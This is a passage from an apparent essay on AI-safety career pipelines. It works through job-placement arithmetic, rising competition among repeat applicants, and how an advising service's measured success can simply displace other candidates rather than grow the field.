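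A single program can still have a much higher transition rate than the average. Zurek cites a MATS figure that 80 percent of people who took part in the program before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. Suppose selective fellowships placed 80 percent of 500 graduates. They would fill 400 of the 600 jobs, leaving 200 for the other 2,500 people, enough for 8 percent of them. A part-time course with an 8 percent transition rate might therefore be teaching well, with few jobs left for its graduates.

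Competition also grows over time. In the basic example, 2,400 people finish the year without a job. If half of them try again, 4,200 people compete for the next year's 600 jobs, and the share who get one falls to 14 percent.

Suppose a new advising service helps 100 experienced professionals, and 30 of them get jobs, when 20 would have without it. A good trial would find that the service helped ten people. But if employers would have filled those ten jobs anyway, ten other candidates missed out on them, and the field gained no workers. The field benefited only to the extent that the new hires were better than the people they displaced, or started sooner.

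If employers would otherwise have left three of the ten jobs empty, the field gained three workers, plus any improvement in the other seven jobs. Coefficient Giving's account of its own hiring suggests that grantmaking jobs often stay empty. Displacement is more likely for a special-projects job with 670 applicants, although the employer may have found only a few it would hire.

The displaced candidates' efforts are not necessarily wasted. Five of the professionals in the interview study had turned to building their own projects, and three more were considering it. Others return to useful work in their old professions. But according to a comment on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines*, when 300 to 500 people apply for each post, the field loses capable candidates who narrowly miss out, because they eventually need an income and find work elsewhere. If a program places one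 professional while another gives up after a year of trying, the field has not grown.
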